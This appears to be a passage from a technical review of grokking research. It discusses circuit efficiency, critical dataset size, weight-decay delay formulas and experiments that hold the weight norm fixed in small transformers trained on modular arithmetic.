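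Varma also described a prediction that isn't in the paper. If the effective κ is small enough, some memorization should survive even with plenty of data and leave a small gap between training and test loss. He said this gap exists, and that the measured efficiencies should predict its size at any amount of data. Comparing the predicted and measured gaps would be a much stricter test than checking that the curves have the right shape.

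### Measuring efficiency

To measure each circuit's efficiency, Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one circuit. For the memorizing circuit, they trained transformers on the p = 113 addition table with random labels. Random labels follow no rule, so they attributed the network's whole norm to memorization. For the generalizing circuit, they trained on large parts of the correctly labelled table and checked that over 95% of the size of the outputs came from the cosine waves of the rotation algorithm. They varied the random seed, the size of the training set and λ, and recorded each network's weight norm and its output for the right answer.

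As predicted, the norm of the memorizing networks for a fixed output rose with the number of examples, while that of the generalizing networks stayed flat.

However, results varied widely between random seeds. Memorizing networks varied much more in norm than generalizing ones, and the most efficient of them were more efficient than the generalizing circuit. Among the generalizing networks, the researchers saw larger norms go with larger outputs only when they compared runs with the same seed and data. They suspect that each algorithm has many versions with different efficiencies and that the starting weights determine which one a network learns. In modular addition, for instance, networks differ in which frequencies they use and how many.

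Using random labels probably overstates the weight norm needed to memorize, because a network can store 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as one fact when the labels are real but not when they are random. Counting such pairs once leaves about 15% fewer facts in a random 30% of the table, and half as many in the full table. The generalizing networks all had large training sets, so the claim that their weight norm stays the same at small sizes rests on the argument that a rule needs no changes to cover new examples.

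In an ordinary run the team examined, the network got every training pair right by step 200, when its weight norm peaked. Between then and step 1,500, the norm fell while the outputs of both circuits rose, so training made the network more efficient before it removed either circuit. By step 1,500 the generalizing circuit had the larger output for the right answer, but the test loss began to fall only at step 3,500. Part of this delay may come from the measurement, which tends to overstate the generalizing circuit's output. Varma's explanation in the interview is that the generalizing circuit is more confident on some pairs than on others, so the memorizing circuit has to shrink well below it before the network gets every pair right.

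The norm falls in other runs too. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, it was already falling smoothly before its sharp drop at the end. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training configurations, and in all 14 with a real delay, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. These observations fit the circuit-efficiency and weight-norm accounts equally well.

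### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues give a general reason why memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows. If adding a training example produced a more efficient network, that network would also have been the better solution for the smaller set, and training on the smaller set should have found it. So, on average, efficiency can only stay the same or fall as examples are added. It stays the same for a circuit that already gets the new example right, and falls for a circuit that has to change to accommodate it.

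With a handful of examples, memorizing should require a smaller weight norm than computing the rule. As examples are added, the norm needed to memorize them grows, while the norm needed to compute the rule stays the same. The number of examples at which the two are equal is the critical dataset size. Weight decay favours the generalizing circuit above this size and the memorizing circuit below it. If a task has few possible inputs, even the full set may be smaller than the critical size.

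In Lyu and colleagues' three-coordinate task, memorizing by summing the labelled examples requires a squared weight norm of about √(2n/π) for a margin of 1, where n is the number of examples. For their 256 examples, that is 12.8, compared with 3 for the true rule. The two norms are equal at n = 14, but the real critical size is larger because some other ways to memorize need a smaller norm. With 14 examples, about a dozen of the 200,000 coordinates and negated coordinates match every label by chance, and using any one of them requires a squared norm of only 1. The critical size therefore depends on which memorizing solution training finds, as the spread between seeds also suggests.

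Weight decay strength drops out of this comparison. With κ = 2, the penalties for an output of w are

(λ/2) w P²_mem and (λ/2) w P²_gen

These are equal when P²_mem = P²_gen, whatever the value of λ. The net push towards the generalizing circuit is (λ/2)(P²_mem − P²_gen), or 1.5λ in the worked example. Halving λ halves the push but can't change its direction. Varma and colleagues therefore predict that weaker decay slows the switch, but that the outcome depends on the circuits' relative efficiency. They tested this by training generalizing networks further on smaller subsets of the data. Test accuracy collapsed at almost the same subset size for every λ they tried.

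The prediction assumes that the squared norms of both circuits scale in the same way with output size. Suppose instead that the generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of w to produce an output of size w, and the memorizing circuit needs 2w^(2/3). The generalizing circuit then has the smaller norm for outputs below 8, and the memorizing circuit does for outputs above 8. Weaker decay allows larger outputs, so λ would influence which circuit weight decay favours. The experiments suggest that this effect is small in modular addition, but it could be larger in other tasks.

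The critical dataset size is also easy to confuse with the smallest training set on which a network groks in practice. Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size for their transformer somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 pairs. *When Data Falls Short* uses the term for a limit of about 25% of the table, below which its networks failed to generalize within 15,000 to 30,000 steps. Grokking takes much longer as the data shrinks, so a threshold based on limited training time is higher than the size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. The paper also reports that a network can generalize below the critical size by imitating one that has already grokked. That experiment used 20% of the table for p = 107, or about 2,290 pairs, which is probably still above the size where memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing.

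### Grokking without weight decay

Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks sometimes grok without it. They speculate that something else, such as the implicit regularization of gradient descent, also favours the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the switch to that circuit depends on the sum of the two effects. If so, weaker decay would delay generalization for longer, but a network trained without decay would still generalize eventually.

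Part of this explanation has a good theoretical basis. Lyu and colleagues' network eventually generalized without weight decay because its margin slowly grew, which amounts to an increase in efficiency. But this growth is far too slow to explain why Power and colleagues' network grokked within a million steps, so some other property of their training would have to drive the network toward the generalizing circuit.

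If the two effects add, the speed of the switch, 1/delay, should be a constant plus a multiple of λ. Suppose a network took 10,000 steps to switch with λ = 1 and 18,000 with λ = 0.5. A straight line through the two speeds would give a delay of 90,000 steps at λ = 0, which an experiment could check. As another test, Daniel Filan, who interviewed Varma for AXRP, suggested taking a network that groks without weight decay, training it further on smaller and smaller subsets of the training data, and looking for a critical size. Varma agreed that the theory predicts one, but added that for some kinds of efficiency the amount of data may be the wrong thing to vary.

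A rising weight norm does not by itself refute the reply. With cross-entropy, the outputs can grow by more than the larger norm alone would produce, so a network's norm and efficiency can rise together. The modular addition network of Kumar and colleagues is a harder case because it was trained with squared error, which gives the outputs fixed targets. If its norm kept rising after it fit the training data, the generalizing solution had a larger norm than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues claim only to cover cross-entropy, but their idea would suggest the opposite result.

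They could answer that some measure other than weight norm was at work, and they do list other constraints, such as limited capacity and interference between circuits. Some evidence supports this. Truong and colleagues summarize *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) as showing that regularization towards sparse or low-rank weights can also drive grokking, often while the ordinary norm grows. But the answer is testable only if someone specifies the measure before running the experiment. Otherwise any preference could count as efficiency, and no result could contradict the theory.

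### Where the slowness comes from

The theory assumes that the generalizing circuit develops slowly. Varma and colleagues consider the reason an unsolved puzzle, but they cite a suggestion from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A generalizing circuit has several parts that are useful only together, so each part gets a strong gradient only once the others exist. In modular addition, for example, the sines and cosines in the first layer don't help produce the answer until later layers combine them. Memorized answers don't depend on one another in this way. In an interview, Varma left open why the first gradient isn't zero, but said the most plausible explanation he had heard was that the random starting weights already contain faint versions of the circuit.

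Kumar and colleagues instead attribute the slowness to lazy training, which they argue explains why earlier work, including that of Varma and colleagues, linked grokking to large initial weights. Varma and colleagues hold a similar view for images and other ordinary tasks, where they think large initial weights supply the missing third ingredient. They expect a different cause for modular arithmetic.

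The transformer's features start to change long before it groks, so the evidence there favours Varma and colleagues on this point. Lazy training is the better explanation for the two-layer networks trained with plain gradient descent.

Lazy training also doesn't explain why a network that has already learned the right features would lose them when the training set shrinks. Efficiency does, because memorizing a small set takes little weight norm. The two accounts therefore mostly explain different things, since the initialization scale affects how long the network stays with its first solution, while relative efficiency affects which solution it keeps under weight decay.

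## How long the delay lasts and how much weight decay is too much

If circuit efficiency determines which solution weight decay favours, the strength of the decay should mostly affect how long the network takes to reach it. Liu and colleagues derived a simple estimate of that time by assuming that once a network has fitted its training data, only weight decay changes its weights.

### The delay formula

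Decoupled weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. Let the norm be w₀ when the network has just fitted its training data and w_c when it generalizes. The delay is then the number of steps n for which

w₀(1 − ηλ)ⁿ = w_c

Because ηλ is small, this gives

delay ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

In the teacher-student task, the student does best at about α = 1, so a student that starts at α = 2 has to halve its norm. This takes about ln 2/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With η = 0.0003, that is about 77,000 steps at λ = 0.03 and 2,300 at λ = 1. With λ = 0, the norm never halves. At λ = 0.02, the formula gives 116,000 steps, but Liu and colleagues trained for only 100,000, so the network would have seemed unable to generalize.

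When they varied λ between 0.03 and 1 at α = 2, the time to fit the training set did not depend on λ, and the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it. The formula assumes decoupled weight decay, but they say only that they used Adam, not whether the decay was decoupled.

The formula depends on the logarithm of the initialization scale, as does Lyu and colleagues' (1/λ) log α theorem. If the network generalizes at about the norm of a standard initialization, squaring α lengthens the delay as much as halving λ does. Liu and colleagues varied the two settings together, but they used only two values of α and three of λ, which is too few to check this. At α = 0.5, the student generalized quickly at all three values of λ, including zero. This supports the idea that a network that starts below w_c doesn't need to shrink, so the decay strength makes little difference.

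For arithmetic, Liu and colleagues worked out a longer version, which adds the time the network spends improving its representation once its norm is too small for the old one. The total time is

delay ≈ (ln(w₀/w_c) + h tan ψ) / (ηλ)

Here h is how far the representation has to improve, and the angle ψ measures how much of the weight decay's pull the loss cancels during that improvement. More training data makes ψ smaller and the delay shorter. With too little data, training never reaches the generalizing solution, however long it lasts. The delay is still proportional to 1/(ηλ), but it can be much longer than the norm ratio alone implies.

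### Sweeps on addition and on digits

The 1/λ rule held best in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues used for addition modulo 113. Liu and colleagues trained it on 30% of the table with AdamW and η = 0.001, and the time to generalize followed 1/λ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds consistently took longer than others, but the rule held within each seed.

On MNIST, with α = 9 and 1,000 training images, the formula held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger decay interfered with training. Weaker decay led to generalization sooner than the formula predicts, which Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute to implicit regularization, the optimizer's own tendency towards simpler solutions. So the formula probably gives an upper limit on the delay at very small λ, at least on images.

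A 1/λ rule also appears outside grokking. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, who found that ordinary networks reach their best test performance after a number of steps proportional to 1/λ.

### The norm-separation law

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, a March preprint, set out to prove the estimate and test it more widely. (This is a different paper from the one by Truong, Doan and colleagues on networks held at a fixed norm.) Their law says that, up to a constant factor, the delay is

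(1/γ) ln(w₀²/w_c²)

where γ is ηλ for plain gradient descent and at least ηλ for AdamW. The proof assumes that the network sits where the training gradient is zero, so it formalizes the same picture of weights that only shrink.

The squares matter when comparing the law with measurements. Since ln(x²) = 2 ln x, the law with γ = ηλ gives twice the delay of the simple formula. But a squared norm shrinks at a rate of 2ηλ per step, twice as fast as the norm itself, so the two factors of two should cancel. The theorem is unaffected because it does not specify the constant.

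To test the dependence on λ, they trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with AdamW, η = 0.001 and ten seeds per value. The last column below applies the simple formula to their measured norms:

| λ | Runs that generalized | Norm once fitted | Norm at the end | Measured delay (steps) | ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | 122 | 123 | – | – |
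| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 121 | 109 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 116 | 44 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 101 | 31 | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 79 | 24 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 51 | 16 | 990 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 24.5 | 24.5 | – | 0 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | 15 | – | – |

(The preprint lists delays only after dividing them by the predicted dependence on λ and the norms. The measured column undoes that division, so its values are approximate.)

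For λ between 0.1 and 1, the simple formula gives delays within about 20% of the measured ones. For most values of λ, the law as written, with γ = ηλ, gives delays about twice as long as those measured.

Truong and colleagues compare λ with the step at which the network generalizes, counted from the start of training. When λ increases tenfold, to 1, that step falls only sixfold, from 12,700 to 2,100. They attribute the shortfall to stronger decay compressing the norm ratio, but in their table the logarithm of the ratio rises from 1.94 to 2.28. The better explanation is that their count includes the time spent fitting the training pairs, which takes up about half of the 2,100 steps at λ = 1. The delay alone falls about twelvefold, while the formula, with the measured norms, gives an 8.5-fold drop.

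They also overstate what AdamW adds. At λ = 1, weight decay alone would shrink the squared norm by 0.2% per step, but it shrank by only about 0.14%. The training loss therefore seems to have slowed the shrinking by about 30%, as one would expect if the network has to keep its outputs large enough to fit the data. They report a 41% speed-up because they compare the 0.14% with ηλ, which is 0.1%.

The agreement is limited evidence because the formula uses w_c, which here is a norm measured after the network has generalized. The match shows that decay accounts for the shrinking norm, but not why the network generalizes at w_c. The table is also evidence against a single critical norm for the task, since the final norm falls from 44 to 16 as λ rises.

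To predict the delay, Truong and colleagues estimated the final norm from the first 100 or so steps after fitting. Over 60 seeds at one setting, the predictions were off by 35% on average, and 57 of the 60 were too long. The delay varied by only about 19% between seeds, so always guessing the average delay from earlier runs would be more accurate.

### Where the formula does worst

If only the product ηλ matters, lowering the learning rate should lengthen the delay exactly as lowering λ does. But in Truong and colleagues' runs at λ = 1, cutting η twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001, raised the time to generalize 119-fold, from 840 steps to about 100,000. They report a good straight-line fit against 1/η (R² = 0.92), but the line puts generalization before step 0 for the two largest learning rates, so the slowest runs evidently dominate the fit. They suggest that the weight norm after the network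 fits the training data may itself depend on η, which is possible but untested.

In a smaller grid that varied η and λ together, the time multiplied by ηλ should have been constant, but its standard deviation was nearly three times its mean.

They also varied the prime p from 53 to 127. The delay fell from 2,086 to 585 steps, and the norm ratio fell too, consistent with the law. But the change in the ratio accounts for only 1.7-fold of the 3.6-fold drop in the delay. The training set is half the table, so it also grew with p, from about 1,400 pairs to about 8,000, and more data shortens the delay by itself.

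### Why the fitted exponents differ

The formula says that the delay is proportional to λ⁻¹. Studies that fit a power of λ directly tend to find a weaker dependence.

The largest sweep, in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (September 2026), covers 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers, on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished without diverging, 297 generalized within 150,000 steps. Across those 297, the time to generalize was proportional to λ^(−0.64) and η^(−0.50), so a tenfold increase in λ would shorten it about 4.4-fold.

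Verma (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97 in a May preprint, *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*. As weight decay λ increased from 0.1 to 2, the time to generalize fell from 1,090 passes through the data to 83, or from roughly 10,000 steps to 800. In the fitted law, this time is proportional to (λ − 0.0158)^(−0.757), where 0.0158 is the estimated weight decay below which networks do not grok.

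Much of the gap between these exponents and −1 probably arises because both fits count steps from the start of training rather than from when the model has fit the training data. Suppose fitting the data takes 1,000 steps at any λ and the delay after that is 1,000/λ steps. The total is then 2,000 steps at λ = 1 and 11,000 at λ = 0.1, and a power law through those two points has an exponent of −0.74, even though the delay scales exactly as λ⁻¹. The same effect appears in Truong and colleagues' table, where the exponent between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 is about −0.8 for the total time and −1.1 for the delay.

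The training limit also flattens the fit in the September study, because the fit excludes runs that had not generalized by step 150,000. Most of these slow runs should be ones with weak decay, so the remaining runs at small λ are faster than is typical. The sweep also includes training sets of up to 97% of the table, where there is little delay for weight decay to shorten, and λ did matter less when the training set was larger.

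The norm ratio can depend on λ, because decay acts while the network is still fitting its data. In *A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking*, Luo, Gagné and colleagues (2026) argue that the squared norm when the network has just fitted its data falls roughly exponentially as λ grows. They tested this on permutations of five objects and on arithmetic modulo 127, with ten runs per setting. In Truong and colleagues' table, the norm after fitting drops from 116 to 51 between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but the final norm drops by a larger factor, so the ratio still rises slightly. Which norm falls faster could easily differ between tasks, and the exponent would differ with it.

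Luo and colleagues used Adam with the weight penalty in the loss, and report that the delay between memorization and generalization still varies with λ. Gradient noise from training on random batches probably keeps λ from cancelling out of Adam's step. But Adam still rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so the exponent relating the delay to λ need not match the one for AdamW.

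The September study also found evidence that a network's norm after fitting matters less than how fast that norm shrinks. Among the 14 delayed runs whose norm it tracked, the median network generalized when its norm had fallen to 42% of its value after fitting, which corresponds to a delay of 0.87/(ηλ) in the formula. Networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner, while the absolute norm after fitting was unrelated to the time to generalize (rank correlation 0.06). However, 14 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the norm after fitting.

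### Too little decay, or too little time?

In Truong and colleagues' sweep, no network with λ = 0.01 or below grokked. They conclude that decay this weak leaves no gap between the two norms to drive the network out of memorization. But they judged those runs after 15,000 steps, which is probably too early to tell whether the networks would generalize. At λ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, decay can shrink the weights by at most 14% in that time, and the measured norm fell by 10%. If the delay scales as 1/λ, the delay at λ = 0.1 implies one of about 120,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and 1.2 million at λ = 0.001.

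Verma's threshold comes from a more careful design, with 210 runs at 13 values of λ. A curve fitted to the share of runs that grokked puts the boundary at λ = 0.0158, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.011 to 0.020. Verma also estimates the boundary from how the weights shrink, and that estimate is inversely proportional to the length of training. By that estimate, the threshold depends on training time as well as the network, and doubling the training time would halve it.

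Verma's estimate matches only if the norm shrinks 18.6 times faster than ηλ, a factor Verma attributes to AdamW. Most of that factor may come from the units, since Verma counts time in passes through the data and each pass contains nine or ten steps.

A second experiment tests the role of training time more cleanly. Verma trained 280 networks on four modular operations for 10,000 passes each (90,000–100,000 steps), and the weight decay threshold for the smaller transformer was 0.0077, with an interval from 0.0056 to 0.0106. If the network must shrink to 42% of its norm, as in the September study, the formula gives a minimum λ of about 0.009 for it to do so in that time. The close match is partly luck, because the 42% comes from a different architecture, but it is what we would expect if the threshold depended only on whether the norm shrinks enough before training ends.

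Lack of time doesn't explain every failure. In the same number of passes, Verma's threshold was 0.051 for a four-layer network without attention. At that λ, decay alone could shrink the weights about a hundredfold, far more than any measured ratio. The September study, which also used networks without attention, gives even clearer evidence. At λ = 0.1, fewer than 60% of its runs generalized in 150,000 steps, which is at least 15 times 1/(ηλ). Decay alone would have shrunk the weights more than a millionfold in that time. The training loss must have kept the weights in these networks from shrinking that far, so the formula's basic assumption fails.

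The September study conjectures that memorization is stable below about λ = 1, so that longer training would not help. This is too strong, because in the same study a division network trained on half the table with λ = 0.1 generalized in all five seeds after about 13,000 steps. Boursier and colleagues' theorem is also evidence against the conjecture, at least for smooth regression problems, because it shows that even arbitrarily weak decay moves the weights towards smaller norms on a timescale of 1/λ. That movement can end at a local minimum that doesn't generalize, which may explain some of the failed runs. Other possible causes are very small training sets and unstable training at high learning rates.

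A direct test would keep the data fixed and lengthen each run in proportion to 1/(ηλ). If the weight-decay threshold fell with longer training, it would reflect when the runs were stopped rather than a real limit. None of these sweeps extended its weak-decay runs this way. For transformers on modular arithmetic, the evidence so far favours a threshold that depends on training length.

### When decay destroys the fit

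Strong decay fails differently, by keeping the weights too small to fit the data. In the earlier example of two circuits, the memorizing circuit needs a squared norm of 4 to produce an output of 1, while the generalizing circuit needs a squared norm of 1. An extra unit of output lowers the cross-entropy by at most about 0.99, but it adds a penalty of 2λ for the memorizing circuit and λ/2 for the generalizing one. The penalty therefore exceeds the reduction in cross-entropy above λ ≈ 0.5 for memorizing and above λ ≈ 2 for generalizing, so only the generalizing circuit can survive between those values. These thresholds depend entirely on the assumed norms, but their order should hold whenever the generalizing circuit is more efficient.

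AdamW also limits how large a weight can stay. It normalizes the gradient, so the gradient update changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate η per step, while decay removes ηλ times the weight. The learning rate cancels out, so a weight can't stay much larger than 1/λ, and reducing η doesn't raise this limit. The limit is about 10 at λ = 0.1, which hardly constrains anything, but 0.2 at λ = 5.

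Plain gradient descent fails at much weaker weight decay than AdamW does, because its updates are proportional to the gradient, and decay outweighs a small gradient. Truong and colleagues found that with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, where AdamW grokked in all five runs, gradient descent never fitted the training data and its weights shrank almost to zero. Lyu and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 in their gradient descent experiments, which is ten thousand times weaker.

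How much is too much also depends on the network:

- Truong and colleagues' one-layer transformer mostly failed at λ = 2 and always failed at λ = 5.
- Verma's four-layer transformer still grokked in about 90% of runs or more at λ = 2. At λ = 10 it collapsed, and all its attention heads (the parts that decide which inputs to combine) produced identical patterns.
- The networks in the September study nearly all generalized at λ = 3.

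Larger networks seem to tolerate less weight decay. Verma's smallest transformer, with 0.82 million weights, grokked reliably at λ = 1, while one with 85 million weights collapsed within 3,000 passes. Verma used the same learning rate for both, so the larger network may have needed different settings.

The delay can become long again when weight decay is just below the point of collapse. At λ = 2, the three runs of Truong and colleagues that generalized took about 44,000 steps on average, compared with 2,100 at λ = 1. Their norm was the same after fitting as at the end, so the law gives a delay of zero. Either these networks fitted their training pairs only shortly before they generalized, or something other than the shrinking norm determined when they generalized.

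## Experiments that test whether the weight norm is the cause

The delay formula leaves open whether a falling norm is what makes a network generalize. The claim that weight norm causes grokking can mean three different things:

1. The norm predicts grokking. Networks trained in different ways generalize when their norm reaches about the same value.
2. Changing the norm changes the delay, with everything else kept the same.
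3. Grokking requires a particular norm, and a network kept away from it never generalizes.

The weight norm could predict grokking without influencing it, as a barometer predicts rain. It could also influence the delay before generalization at every value, without grokking requiring any particular value.

### The norm at the moment of grokking

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer network on modular addition with AdamW and recorded its weight norm when test accuracy first reached 90%. With modulus p = 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the training set was 30% or 65% of the addition table. With weight decay λ = 3, the norm varied by less than 1% across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok changed sevenfold.

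The match across training-set sizes is more informative than the match across learning rates, because adding data changes the path the network takes during training. When steps are small, a higher learning rate mostly moves the network along the same path faster, so almost any quantity would have the same value at grokking, whether or not it influenced grokking.

The weight norm at grokking rose from 49 to 63 as λ fell from 3 to 0.3, and from 42 to 67 as p rose from 29 to 97, so it isn't a universal constant.

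Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared networks with different depths, architectures and activation functions. They measured the root-mean-square norm, which is the weight norm divided by the square root of the number of weights. At grokking, it averaged 0.0219 across five networks of the same width, with a standard deviation of 14.5% of the mean. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations grokked at nearly identical norms, though one took 6.9 times as long. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function affects how fast weight decay brings the norm down to a threshold, but not the threshold itself.

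The experiment's own curves suggest another explanation for the consistent norm at grokking. In every configuration, the norm dropped quickly to a low plateau, and the network grokked near the bottom. Because the norm stays nearly constant for a long time on the plateau, it would look consistent at grokking whatever triggered generalization. According to Truong and colleagues, the experiment also used only one seed per configuration.

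### Holding the norm at a chosen value

Liu and colleagues removed most of the delay by holding the norm at one reduced value. To test whether the norm influences the delay, Truong and colleagues later held it at several values above and below 54.6, the norm at which their network grokked when trained without a fixed norm on 40% of the table for p = 59.

Each network first memorized its training pairs as usual. From a fixed step after that, they multiplied all the weight matrices by a common factor after every optimizer step, which kept the total norm at the chosen value. Networks in different conditions shared the same starting weights and training pairs. These are the median numbers of steps to grok over 16 seeds, with λ = 1:

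| Held norm | Relative to 54.6 | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at all of these norms, so none of them was necessary. But the norm strongly affected when they grokked. If ρ is the held norm divided by 54.6, the time to grok was roughly proportional to e^(7.5ρ), so a norm 10% higher about doubled it. This relationship held for ρ from 0.85 to 1.25, but at 1.30 networks grokked in about 70% of the predicted time. Experiments with four values of p from 41 to 71 gave coefficients of ρ between 7.1 and 7.9.

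A high weight norm can appear to prevent grokking if the experiment is too short. At η = 0.001, no network with its norm held at 71.0 grokked within 20,000 steps, and in an earlier report the team concluded that the high norm prevented grokking. When they allowed 160,000 steps, every network grokked within 47,000.

A norm that is too low may prevent generalization. With p = 31 and ρ = 0.85, the networks memorized their training pairs but did not generalize in the time allowed, and their test accuracy rose only slowly. Truong and colleagues suggest that the generalizing solution needs a minimum norm, which is a much weaker requirement than a critical value that every network has to reach.

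The rescaling also cancels weight decay, because it undoes the shrinking at each step. These networks still grokked even though their norm wasn't falling and decay had almost no effect. The limit on the norm evidently did what decay usually does.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Holding the norm at 54.6 gave about the same timing as free training, so the repeated rescaling doesn't cause the delay by itself.
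- Rescaling the norm just once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times 54.6, left the time to grok within about 15% of normal. The optimizer soon brought the norm back.
- Starting with smaller weights and then training freely didn't speed up grokking, because the norm returned towards its usual value.

The result of the single rescaling is consistent with experiments in which a large initialization scale α causes a long delay, because the delay formula predicts that the rescaling has only a small effect. Weight decay needs ln 1.3/(ηλ) steps to shrink a norm that is 30% too large, or about 260 steps at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. This adds little to about 4,000 steps, whereas α = 100 would add about 4,600.

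Truong and colleagues also claim that weight decay can't reproduce what the slow, high-norm runs show, since no free run reached a norm of 63 or more. But they compared the held norms only with free runs at λ between 1 and 8. Their earlier measurements include λ = 0.3, where the network grokked at a norm of 63. If the time to grok is proportional to 1/λ, that network would need about 13,600 steps, close to the 13,426 measured with the norm held at 62.8. This rough estimate suggests that weaker decay does reach these states.

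The argument that the norm is the cause still holds after this correction. Networks whose norm is held fixed undergo almost no effective decay, so if they grok at the same time as freely trained networks with the same norm, decay probably affects the timing by changing the norm.

### Where the result fails to carry over

Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of a one-layer attention model. In the version without layer normalization, the results looked similar, but grokking time rose more steeply with the norm. When the norm was free to change, the network grokked at a norm of about 37. Holding the norm at 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 times that value gave median grokking times of 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps.

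With layer normalization, the total norm no longer predicted grokking. Its value at grokking varied by 15–17% across training-set sizes. Only the norm of the last matrix, which turns the final hidden vector into scores for the answers, stayed nearly constant, varying by 3–5%. Holding a single group of weights at a higher norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and the delay was similar across groups, including this last matrix.

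Layer normalization rescales its input, so enlarging the weights before it barely changes what the network computes. Truong and colleagues therefore limit their claim to networks in which the total weight norm sets the size of the output. This excludes many practical networks, because most modern transformers use layer normalization.

They also tried sparse parity, where the answer is the product of a few relevant bits hidden among many irrelevant ones. On this task, the norm at grokking again depended on weight decay and varied by only about 3% over a fourfold range of learning rates, while the time varied about fourfold. Two other findings failed to carry over:

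- The norm at grokking changed with the amount of training data, so it did not predict grokking across training sets of different sizes.
- Holding the norm high gave the same delays as weakening the decay. Truong and colleagues treat this as a difference from modular addition, but the λ = 0.3 measurement suggests that addition may behave the same way.

They tentatively suggest that the contrast arises because sparse parity has many solutions that generalize, over a range of norms, while modular addition has close to a single solution, at a particular scale.

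### The effective learning rate

Changing the norm also changes how far each training step turns the weight vector. An update of length 1 turns a weight vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a weight vector of length 100 by only about 0.6 degrees.

This relationship is exact if multiplying all the weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. The slope of the loss is then 1/c as large, and the weights are c times as long, so a plain gradient step makes a relative change 1/c² as large. Adam normalizes the slope, so its relative change is 1/c as large. The effective learning rate measures the step size relative to the weights:

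gradient descent: η/‖θ‖²

Adam and similar optimizers: η/‖θ‖

With Adam, η = 0.001 and a weight norm of 50, the effective learning rate (η divided by the norm) is 0.00002. Halving the norm doubles this rate, just as doubling η would. Weight decay might therefore speed up grokking only because it makes the updates larger relative to the weights.

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues make this argument in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They trained a one-block transformer without layer normalization on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, for a million steps, with many combinations of η and λ. They let the norm change freely in half of the runs and periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm in the other half.

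The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently across seeds, while the free networks needed strong weight decay to do the same. Among the free networks, the learning rate mattered more than weight decay. The researchers conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm alone, causes grokking.

The runs show that a network can grok without its norm falling below its starting value. But they don't separate the effect of the norm from that of the effective learning rate, because rescaling stops the norm from growing and so also keeps the effective learning rate from falling. A cleaner test would change the norm and the learning rate η together while keeping their ratio fixed.

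The held-norm grid comes close to such a test. A network with norm 71.0 and η = 0.008 has an effective learning rate about five times that of a network with norm 46.4 and η = 0.001, but it took 16,893 steps to grok, while the other took 1,492. If the effective learning rate alone determined the timing, the first network should have grokked sooner. Here the norm probably acts mainly through the size of the outputs, as in Truong's experiment with cross-entropy.

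### The complication of layer normalization

When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization to their transformer, the rescaled networks failed completely. They attribute the failure to attention. Layer normalization made the inputs to attention much larger, so each position attended almost entirely to a few others, and such sharp attention patterns are hard to train.

A freely trained network can make attention smoother by shrinking the weights that control it, but the rescaled network couldn't because its weight norm was fixed. To solve this, the researchers applied weight decay only to the scale parameters of layer normalization, which set the size of its outputs. The rescaled networks then grokked.

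So a high effective learning rate wasn't sufficient, and the size of one set of internal signals mattered even with the weight norm fixed. Lyle and colleagues accept this and conclude that generalization also requires a loss landscape in which changes to the features lead to a smooth, generalizing solution.

Using this corrected setup, they then showed that raising the learning rate could trigger grokking. They trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for grokking. Raising it to 0.01, even late in training, produced rapid feature changes and grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did not. Since rescaling kept the norm constant, a fall in the norm can't explain these changes.

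The two groups' results are less contradictory than they seem. When the weights set the size of the outputs, the weight norm has a large effect of its own. Layer normalization removes most of that effect, and the remaining influences are the learning rate and the size of the signals entering attention.

### Generalizing while the norm grows

Weight decay keeps the ordinary weight norm, or L2 norm, small. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau replaced weight decay with penalties on the L1 and nuclear norms. Penalizing the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, favours networks with many zero weights. Penalizing the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, favours low-rank matrices, whose rows are all combinations of a few independent ones.

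A ReLU network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97 grokked under all three penalties tested. Weaker penalties or lower learning rates lengthened the delay before it generalized. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm of the weights rose while the network generalized.

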